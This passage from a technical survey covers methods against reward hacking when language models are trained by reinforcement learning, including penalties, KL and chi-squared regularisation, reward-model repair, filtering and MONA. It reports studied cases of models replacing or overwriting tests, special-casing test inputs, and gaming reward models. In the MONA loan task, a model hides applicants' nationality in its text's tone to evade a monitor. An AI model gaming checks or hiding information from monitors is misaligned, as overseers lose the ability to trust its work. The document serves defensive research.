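### Coverage, penalty size and kind of hack

The experiments differ too much for their hacking rates to be compared directly. Sorting the experiments by what the detector covered and how large the penalty was makes the pattern easier to see.

| Experiment | Kind of hack | What the detector covered | Size of the penalty | Result |
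|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, perfect detector (Wong and colleagues) | Replacing the tests | Every hack | The full reward for correctness | About 0% hacking |
| LeetCode, 90% detector (Wong and colleagues) | Replacing the tests | 90% of hacks, at random | The full reward for correctness | One run of three learned to hack |
| Arithmetic game (*Countdown-Code*) | Editing the test or the problem | Every hack | 25–75% of the reward | Below 20% hacking |
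| Counselling (Baldo and colleagues) | Habits that a reward model favours | Habits already on the list | 0.5 points for each habit | Fewer than two habits per reply, against more than four |
| Emotion recognition (Lian and colleagues) | Listing extra words | Every extra word | Grows with the number of extra words | No overlong lists |

When the detector catches every hack, the penalty's size matters less. In the arithmetic game, penalties kept hacking below 20% even though a hack still earned at least a quarter of its reward. If the detector misses a random tenth of hacks, the size can determine whether the penalty works. The LeetCode calculation suggests that a penalty one point larger would have worked, because the loss on flagged hacks would have outweighed the full reward for unflagged ones.

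A larger penalty cannot make up for a kind of hack that the detector never flags, such as the one that reached about 26% in Ward and colleagues' experiment.

Which of these situations is more likely depends on the kind of hack. Replacing a test or editing a file leaves a definite trace, so one rule can cover many versions of the hack. Habits that please a reward model leave no common trace, and Dynalize was still adding penalties at step 187 of 200, long after it had dealt with the first habits it found.

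## Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

A penalty on detected hacks requires a person or program to recognise the hack. Developers can avoid this requirement by penalising the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. They subtract an amount from the score that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. If the reference model rarely hacks, a policy that hacks all the time must be far from it, whatever the hack is. Staying close also helps when the score comes from a reward model, which tends to be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on.

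### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which policy is best. Let

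$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results. If one answer earns $\Delta R$ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$.

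Suppose a hack has a probability of 0.0009 under the reference model, as in the LeetCode experiment, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other output.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Hack's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.66% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95% |

A policy that always hacks has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.0009)\approx7.0$, so the penalty for this hack is at most $7.0\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is 0.7, less than the 1 point the hack gains. If the hack were ten times rarer, the maximum penalty would rise by only $2.3\beta$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy would still hack 66% of the time. Rarity therefore gives weak protection against a hack with a large reward gap, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, while doubling the gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

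A larger $\beta$ also limits legitimate improvement. Dymetman calculates that if the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 90% of the time only when $\beta$ is about 0.23. At that setting, the policy would use the hack about 7% of the time on a problem where nothing else earns the reward. If the reference model already succeeds half the time, a $\beta$ of 0.45 is enough to reach 90%, so the same $\beta$ has different effects on different problems.

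The hack takes over only on problems where honest attempts rarely succeed. At the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If correct answers start at 20% and earn as much as the hack, they remain about 222 times as common as the hack at every $\beta$, so the hack never exceeds 0.45% of answers.

This protection assumes that training reaches the optimum, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman gives the example of a small model that writes sequences of three tokens and is rewarded when the first and last match. Nine sequences qualify, but the model's choice of each token depends only on the previous one, so it can't reproduce the optimal spread over all nine. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Training could similarly concentrate probability on a hack that works the same way on every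 problem, although the toy model contains no hacks.

The penalty also does little to stop a hack from getting started. In the earlier two-behaviour model, where $\theta$ is the hack's logit and $\theta_0$ its starting value, the gradient becomes

$$p(1-p)\,[\Delta R-\beta(\theta-\theta_0)].$$

At the start $\theta=\theta_0$, so the penalty contributes nothing. It grows only as the hack becomes more common, and with $\Delta R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it does not cancel the reward until the logit has risen by 10.

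Moya and colleagues point out more generally that the penalty depends on the policy and the reference model but not on which accepted answers are correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. In their example, a related penalty pulls the relative odds of two accepted answers back to their reference values. If the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one have risen above the reference value, this penalty makes the wrong answer more common again.

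### Catastrophic Goodhart

The hack above could gain only 1 point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors in the reward that can be arbitrarily large. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. If the errors have such a distribution, a policy can gain any amount of average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the trusted model as close to zero as we like.

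The construction takes all answers with a reward above some threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Since each has a reward above $t$, they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$, where $\bar F(t)$ is the share of the reference model's answers above the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

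The table shows how small the penalty for this becomes with the heavy-tailed grading error from the earlier example, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each policy in the table matches the reference model but produces more answers with huge grading errors, enough to raise the average proxy reward by 10.

| Errors made more common | Their share of answers | KL divergence | Largest possible gain in true value |
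|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 6.7% | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.014 | 0.17 |

If errors were normally distributed, the same gain would need a KL divergence of at least 50. The last column applies Aouad and colleagues' limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, to a normally distributed true value with $\sigma=1$. But if the error is independent of true value, the actual gain in true value is zero.

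The result needs three assumptions. The proxy reward must be heavy-tailed under the reference model, with a finite mean. True value must be light-tailed, so that a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The reward must also depend only on the finished text, as it normally does for a chatbot. Error and true value need not be independent. Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result for the case where error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. In that case, lowering $\beta$ raises the optimal policy's true value without limit.

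These theorems show that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the result, objected that the policy would have to sample the extreme answers during training, where their rewards would be obvious outliers. The reply accepted this as a fair criticism of current methods. Training may also be unlikely to sample such answers. With the error distribution above, a run of 51,200 rollouts, the size of Wong and colleagues' runs, would have about a 1% chance of containing any error above 100. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true value might grow too.

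They also tested whether reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with high rewards raised Starling's score only from about 0.3 to 2.2. The sequence it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by roughly 0.02.

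This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and measured rewards rather than errors. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked.

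A bounded reward, such as a grade of 0 or 1, prevents this failure by ruling out unlimited gains. Small gains can still produce hacks, though, and the one that reached 95% in the earlier table gained only 1 point. Bounding can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose capped reward would leave it no reason to account for very large gains or losses. Another remedy, suggested in the forum post, is to cap how many times more likely any action can become than it was under the reference model. With a cap of 20, a hack that starts at 0.09% could never exceed 1.8%.

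### Distance between the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a base policy both to define reward hacking and to prevent it. It defines a proxy as a score with a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people usually do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast and left the cars behind them stuck.

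Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one does not count almost every imperfect proxy as hackable. It is also narrower than the everyday meaning of reward hacking, because it excludes a policy that often exploits a loophole but still does better than a weak base policy.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the earlier visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$, scaled so that a policy's counts add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence from the base policy is

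$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

If $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ are the changes in average proxy and true reward, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

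Suppose the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.09% of the time, and the proxy gives 1 point for either. The correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.997, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is about 0.03. A policy that always hacks gains 0.80 in proxy reward, but its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ divergence from the base policy is 33.3, so the penalty is 1.00 and the net score is −0.20. This matches the change in true reward, since the success rate falls from 20% to zero. For a policy that always answers correctly, the penalty is 0.06.

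Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. If a policy always does something that the base policy does with probability $p$, KL is $\log(1/p)$, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about $1/\sqrt p$. Making a hack ten times rarer under the base policy adds 2.3 to the KL divergence but multiplies $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ by 3.2. A chi-squared penalty also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found, provided the errors have finite variance, because a policy can raise its average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations.

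$\lambda$ is hard to choose because it depends on an unknown correlation. If a developer estimated the correlation by checking 500 of the base policy's answers, there would be a 64% chance of finding no hacks. In that case, the correlation would appear perfect and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the states that policies visit, not just their actions in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalties on action probabilities generally cannot provide a guarantee like the one above. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they could differ for systems that hold long conversations or use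 tools.

They tested this in four settings. The proxy was average speed in the traffic simulation, left out the political damage caused by restrictions in the pandemic simulation, and prioritised saving money on insulin in the diabetes simulation. In the chatbot task, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

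| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. Chi-squared penalties on states and actions achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. In the diabetes simulation, most of the benefit came from comparing visited states, since a KL penalty that included them did almost as well (−48.9). A KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best penalised result in the pandemic simulation (−10.24). For the chatbot, the difference between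 the penalties is small compared with the variation between runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty size, which they identified using the true reward. A developer would have to choose the size without knowing the true reward, although chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of sizes. It is also harder to compare the states two policies visit than the actions they take, because a second network has to learn which policy a state came from, and the training software estimates the divergence from that network's outputs.

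### Steering towards flat regions

Staying near a reference model limits legitimate learning too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed letting the policy move freely but steering it away from places where the proxy reward changes sharply. Their method maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

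where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument is that penalising the gradient leads training towards flat maxima, where similar answers usually get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one. Avoiding jumps therefore keeps the policy where the proxy is more accurate. A judge that gives a wrong answer top marks because of odd formatting would produce such a jump.

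The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, but language models choose discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of similarity between answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward may not change gradually between similar answers.

The experiments are encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using either a fixed rule or a small language model to mark the answers. The small model was easy to exploit even though its input included the right answer. Without a penalty, policies learned to add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised their marks while their accuracy fell. In a separate chat task, the researchers used a reward model and measured how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers.

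| Training | Maths, language-model judge (1.5B) | Maths, fixed rule (0.5B) | Chat win rate (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% | 56.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty prevented the collapse with the language-model judge but reduced accuracy with the fixed rule. The gradient penalty did best in all three cases. It needs a second gradient calculation, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment. That added little to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

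Ackermann and colleagues also studied *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Each reset lets the policy multiply its probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ again, so two rounds at $\beta=0.2$ have the same optimum as one at $\beta=0.1$. In the earlier example, the second round would raise the hack's probability from 12% to 95%. However, lowering $\beta$ alone did not work as well as resetting, and Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter regions that training finds between resets.

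A gradient penalty can slow the spread of a hack, but it barely penalises a policy that has fully adopted one, because the reward is flat there. In the two-behaviour model the gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta R$, which is largest when the policy hacks half the time and close to zero when it hacks almost every time. Moya and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts everything, where the gradient is zero however many answers are wrong. This weakness may explain why gradient regularisation only delayed hacking in Deng and colleagues' experiment with a loophole in the prompt, where projecting updates onto trusted directions worked better. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not observe this.

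### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also detect unreliable scores with an ensemble. They train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest score any of them gives it, or by the average minus a multiple of their disagreement. An answer that exploits a flaw in only one model then gains little. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because models trained on the same preferences can share the same errors. If every model gives padded answers a high score, for example, the ensemble doesn't penalise padding.

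### KL penalties in training on verifiable rewards

When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and coding, some developers now keep the KL penalty and others drop it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most such systems at the time, including DeepSeek-R1, used GRPO with a standard KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and OLMo have since dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as commonly added, and *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) uses one to prevent excessive drift. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) removes it by setting $\beta$ to zero and cites other recent work that does the same.

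The case for dropping the penalty is that it slows training. Dymetman notes that some researchers also consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning, where a policy may need to move far from its starting point. A fixed rule also does not become less accurate when answers become unusual, whereas a reward model can. Those who keep the penalty often do so for stability, which is the reason *CLIPO* (2026) gives for including it.

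Neither side's reasons have much to do with loopholes in the checking program. Dropping the penalty removes whatever limit it placed on exploiting them, but a penalty small enough to allow large gains on hard problems would have provided little protection anyway. For example, a coding hack that earns 3 points more than a failed attempt would still reach a probability of 95% at a $\beta$ of 0.3.

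## Repairing the objective compared with limiting what the optimiser learns from

A penalty changes the score that training optimises. Developers can instead leave the score as it is and restrict what the optimiser learns from. Both approaches act on the same update, which for a batch of $N$ rollouts is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,M\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i\sum_t A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),\qquad A_{i,t}=\sum_{j=t}^{t+H}r_{i,j}-b.$$

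Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action that rollout $i$ takes at step $t$ in situation $s_{i,t}$, $r_{i,j}$ is the reward at step $j$, $b$ is the average that turns a reward into an advantage, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. In ordinary training, every $k_i$ is 1, the horizon $H$ reaches the end of the rollout, and $M$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Each remedy alters one of these four quantities:

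| Quantity | What it controls | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{i,j}$ | The reward | Closing a loophole, correcting a reward model, adding a penalty |
| $k_i$ | Whether a rollout counts | Filtering |
| $H$ | How many later rewards count towards an action | Training each action on its immediate reward |
| $M$ | Which parameters or directions can change | Gradient routing, projection onto trusted directions |

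### What each remedy does to an attractor

If a developer closes a loophole, the hack earns no more than any other failed attempt, so it stops being an attractor. This applies to every version of the hack that needed the loophole, including those nobody has noticed. A penalty lowers a hack's average reward only to the extent that the detector flags it. Filtering leaves the hack's reward unchanged, so the hack can remain an attractor, but the model learns from fewer examples of it.

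Apart from the overall scale of the update, filtering out the flagged rollouts has the same effect as keeping them and giving each a reward of $m$, the average reward of the other rollouts. The average over all the rollouts would then also be $m$, so the flagged rollouts would have an advantage of zero and the others would have the same advantages as under filtering.

Filtering out a flagged hack has the same effect as scoring it as an average attempt, whereas a penalty can score it below average. Suppose a rare hack earns $\Delta R$ more than other attempts. With recall $r$ and no false positives, filtering reduces its lead to about $(1-r)\Delta R$, which is never negative. At 90% recall the hack spreads about ten times more slowly, which may be slow enough for a training run of ordinary length. A penalty of $\lambda$ on each flagged attempt reduces the lead to $\Delta R-\lambda r$, which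 is negative if $\lambda$ is large enough.

The earlier example of hacks A and B shows what happens to a hack that the detector misses. The policy there used A in 90% of rollouts, honest work in 9% and B in 1%, and the detector flagged most of A but very little of B. Counting each filtered rollout as zero, the average advantages are:

| Behaviour | No remedy | Filtering | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
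| Hack A | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Hack B | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.64 |
| Honest work | −0.64 | −0.45 | +0.04 |

Removing most of the A rollouts lowers the average that B is compared with, so filtering pulls the policy towards B. The penalty does this too, and more strongly, but it also makes honest work score above average. In a policy with a separate logit for each behaviour, if the detector flagged every A, filtering would leave A's logit unchanged and each unflagged B would have an advantage of +0.54. This is consistent with the LeetCode experiments, where filtering prevented hacking less reliably than penalties did.

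### Repairing the score

Closing the loophole in the LeetCode task kept hacking at about 0%, but the researchers knew exactly what the loophole was. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, list what this kind of patching assumes. Before the behaviour causes serious harm, someone must notice that it is bad, find a fix that does not break the system, and be able to replace the old model with the new one. Farquhar and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for current systems but expect them to fail as models learn strategies that people do not understand.

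When the score comes from a reward model, a developer can sometimes repair it without retraining. A typical reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers $h$, its final hidden state, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit only the weights $w$. They collect pairs of good and hacked answers, keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hack, and average the change in $h$ from the good answer to the hacked one. They repeat this for three or four kinds of hack and then subtract from $w$ the part that lies along these directions:

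$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose $h$ measures only accuracy, with a weight of 2, and confident tone, with a weight of 1. A careful answer has $h=(3,1)$ and scores 7, while a hacked one has $h=(2,4)$ and scores 8. The hacking direction is $(-1,3)$. With $\alpha=1$ the weights become 2.1 and 0.7, and both answers score 7. With $\alpha=1.25$ they become 2.125 and 0.625, so the careful answer still scores 7 but the hacked one scores 6.75.

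In general, the average gap between the hacked and good answers used to find a direction is zero at $\alpha=1$, and above 1 the edit reverses the preference. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so in practice the edit works as a mild penalty on each direction.

They assembled 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hack, such as citing false authorities or removing necessary caveats from legal advice, and tested the edit on the 967 pairs not used to find the directions or choose $\alpha$. Most hacked answers matched the length and structure of the good ones. Before editing, the reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but one model did so in only 21% of the pairs with missing caveats. On the kinds of hack that the edit targeted, average accuracy rose from about 62% to 86%, a larger gain than from fine-tuning on the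 same examples. The paper's summary gives a rise of 21.1 points, slightly less than its results for individual models imply. Accuracy on the other kinds rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three.

These results concern fixed pairs of answers, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited reward models. Training would push a policy towards high scores along every remaining direction. In the counselling experiment with Dynalize, a corrected reward model predicted people's preferences as well as before, but the policy learned new ways to exploit it.

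### Four ways to use the same diagnosis

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that has already learned to hack. It trains a new reward model to distinguish that model's answers from the ones it gave before reinforcement learning, which reconstructs what training rewarded. In tests on known reward models, the reconstructed scores correlated with the real ones at 0.86 to 0.91.

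A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes a hidden state using a few active features from a large dictionary, then splits each score into contributions from separate features. Beigi and colleagues mark a feature as suspect if it raises the score of known hacks and does so by at least two standard deviations more than usual. The reward is then the sum of a clean part, $R_{\text{clean}}$, and a hacking part, $R_{\text{hack}}$. They compared four ways of using this split to retrain the model:

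- *Clean reward*: optimise $R_{\text{clean}}$ alone.
- *Adversarial penalty*: optimise $R_{\text{clean}}-\eta R_{\text{hack}}$, where $\eta$ now sets the size of the penalty.
- *Constraint*: optimise $R_{\text{clean}}$ while keeping the average of $R_{\text{hack}}$ below a ceiling. The training software raises the penalty when the average exceeds the ceiling and lowers it when the average is below.
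- *Filtered distillation*: sample several answers to each prompt, choose the one with the best penalised score, discard it if $R_{\text{hack}}$ is still too high, and fine-tune on the rest.

| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Rate of longer but worse answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 18.2% |
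| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 16.8% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% |
| Constraint | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% |
| Filtered distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% |

The first two columns come from a test with a known true reward, and the last two from separate tests of length bias and excessive caution.

Penalising the suspect features probably worked better than ignoring them because the retraining also used a KL penalty, with the hacking model as its reference. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's relative odds between equally rewarded answers, so the policy keeps hacking if hacked answers earn as much reward as others. Subtracting $\eta R_{\text{hack}}$ lowers the reward for hacked answers, so training makes them less likely. A developer who repairs the reward after a hack has spread may therefore also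 need a temporary penalty, or a reference model from before the hack.

Beigi and colleagues estimate that filtered distillation achieved about 80% of the gains with half the compute. It also uses the penalised score to choose among answers, so it doesn't test filtering alone. All four strategies need roughly 100 to 500 known hacks, so they cannot target a kind of hack that nobody has seen.

### Filtering out every hack can still teach hacking

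Even a perfect detector may not be enough if it checks only the final answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass it only by treating that test's input as a special case. When they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, it wrote them in 28% of its answers.

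They then removed every hack, using a language model as a judge and checking many of the answers by hand. This left 146 honest answers. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked considerably more than before the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on honest answers with the prompts left unchanged hacked less than before.

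The proposed explanation is that the filter removed dishonest programs but kept the reasoning that preceded the honest ones. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the remaining answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it considered adding special cases before writing a correct program. Fine-tuning reinforces the whole text, including the reasoning, so the model learned to think about passing tests even without the instruction.

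Fine-tuning on answers that reason about passing the tests could increase hacking even if all of those answers end honestly. As an invented example, suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers, and hacks in 40% of those and in 1% of the rest. Its overall hack rate is 4.9%. Suppose fine-tuning on the filtered answers then raises the share with such reasoning to 50%, but halves both hack rates because every example ends honestly. The overall hack rate becomes $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.005\approx10\%$, about twice the original.

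The same calculation suggests that the method should reduce hacking in a model that already thinks about the tests most of the time. Consistent with this, when other models were fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's answers, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. Every model still hacked more than it did after fine-tuning with the instruction left in place. This comparison also addresses the alternative explanation that the answers carried a hidden trace of the model that wrote them, since such traces should not transfer easily to a different model.

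Commenters on the post pointed out that the decisive test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. The effect has appeared only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack. The effect depends on the change of prompt, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary filtering backfires, but it does show that the label on a final answer may not determine what a model learns from the text before it.

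In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), the model writes its answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained as if it had written them in response to prompts that permit misbehaviour. The paper reports that this prevents several kinds of hack, including overwriting evaluation functions, without changing the reward.

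### MONA: training each action on foresight

Some hacks need several steps. A model might write easy tests, for example, and later write a program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because rewards from the end of a rollout also reinforce the actions that made them possible. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, cuts this link:

1. The policy takes one action, such as writing a set of tests.
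2. An overseer scores the action for its immediate result and for how much it is likely to help with the rest of the task. The overseer does not wait to see what follows.
3. Training uses this score as the action's whole reward. Nothing that happens later changes it.
4. The policy takes its next action and receives a separate score.

This sets $H=0$ in the update at the start of this section. At each step, the policy maximises $r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training would also add all the rewards that follow. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose early steps look useful to the overseer.

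Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a two-step programming task with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote tests and received up to about 0.1 points for their correctness, but none for their thoroughness. It then wrote a program and received up to 1 point for passing its own tests. Suppose careful and trivial tests both earn 0.09, and the later program passes 50% of the careful tests but all of the trivial ones (these pass rates are invented). Ordinary training credits the careful tests with 0.59 and the trivial ones with 1.09, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.09, so it favours neither.

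In ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores, so MONA's programs were better only because of its shorter horizon.

In a second task, the model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided using only the rewritten text. The task was designed so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant's position more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, and it scored higher than is possible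 without knowing nationality. Changing the stated nationality made its decisions much worse, but did not affect those of the model trained with MONA, which were about as good as possible without that information.

One experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used hidden signals. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

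### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA cannot reinforce a good strategy if the overseer does not foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. Ordinary training could discover such a move because it led to wins, but an overseer would probably have scored it low.

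How much performance MONA loses depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. If the overseer's approval of each action equals the future reward an expert would earn by finishing the task from there, MONA chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If the approval instead equals the future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy.

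One experiment varied the foresight in a small grid puzzle. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and collect a reward for each of the two boxes. With accurate foresight and a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. With noisy foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, so the developer had to find a range of horizons long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

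MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate. MONA is also not guaranteed to prevent longer hacks, since a policy may happen to find one whose first step earns approval. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring, but they propose studying it for systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

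### Decoupled approval

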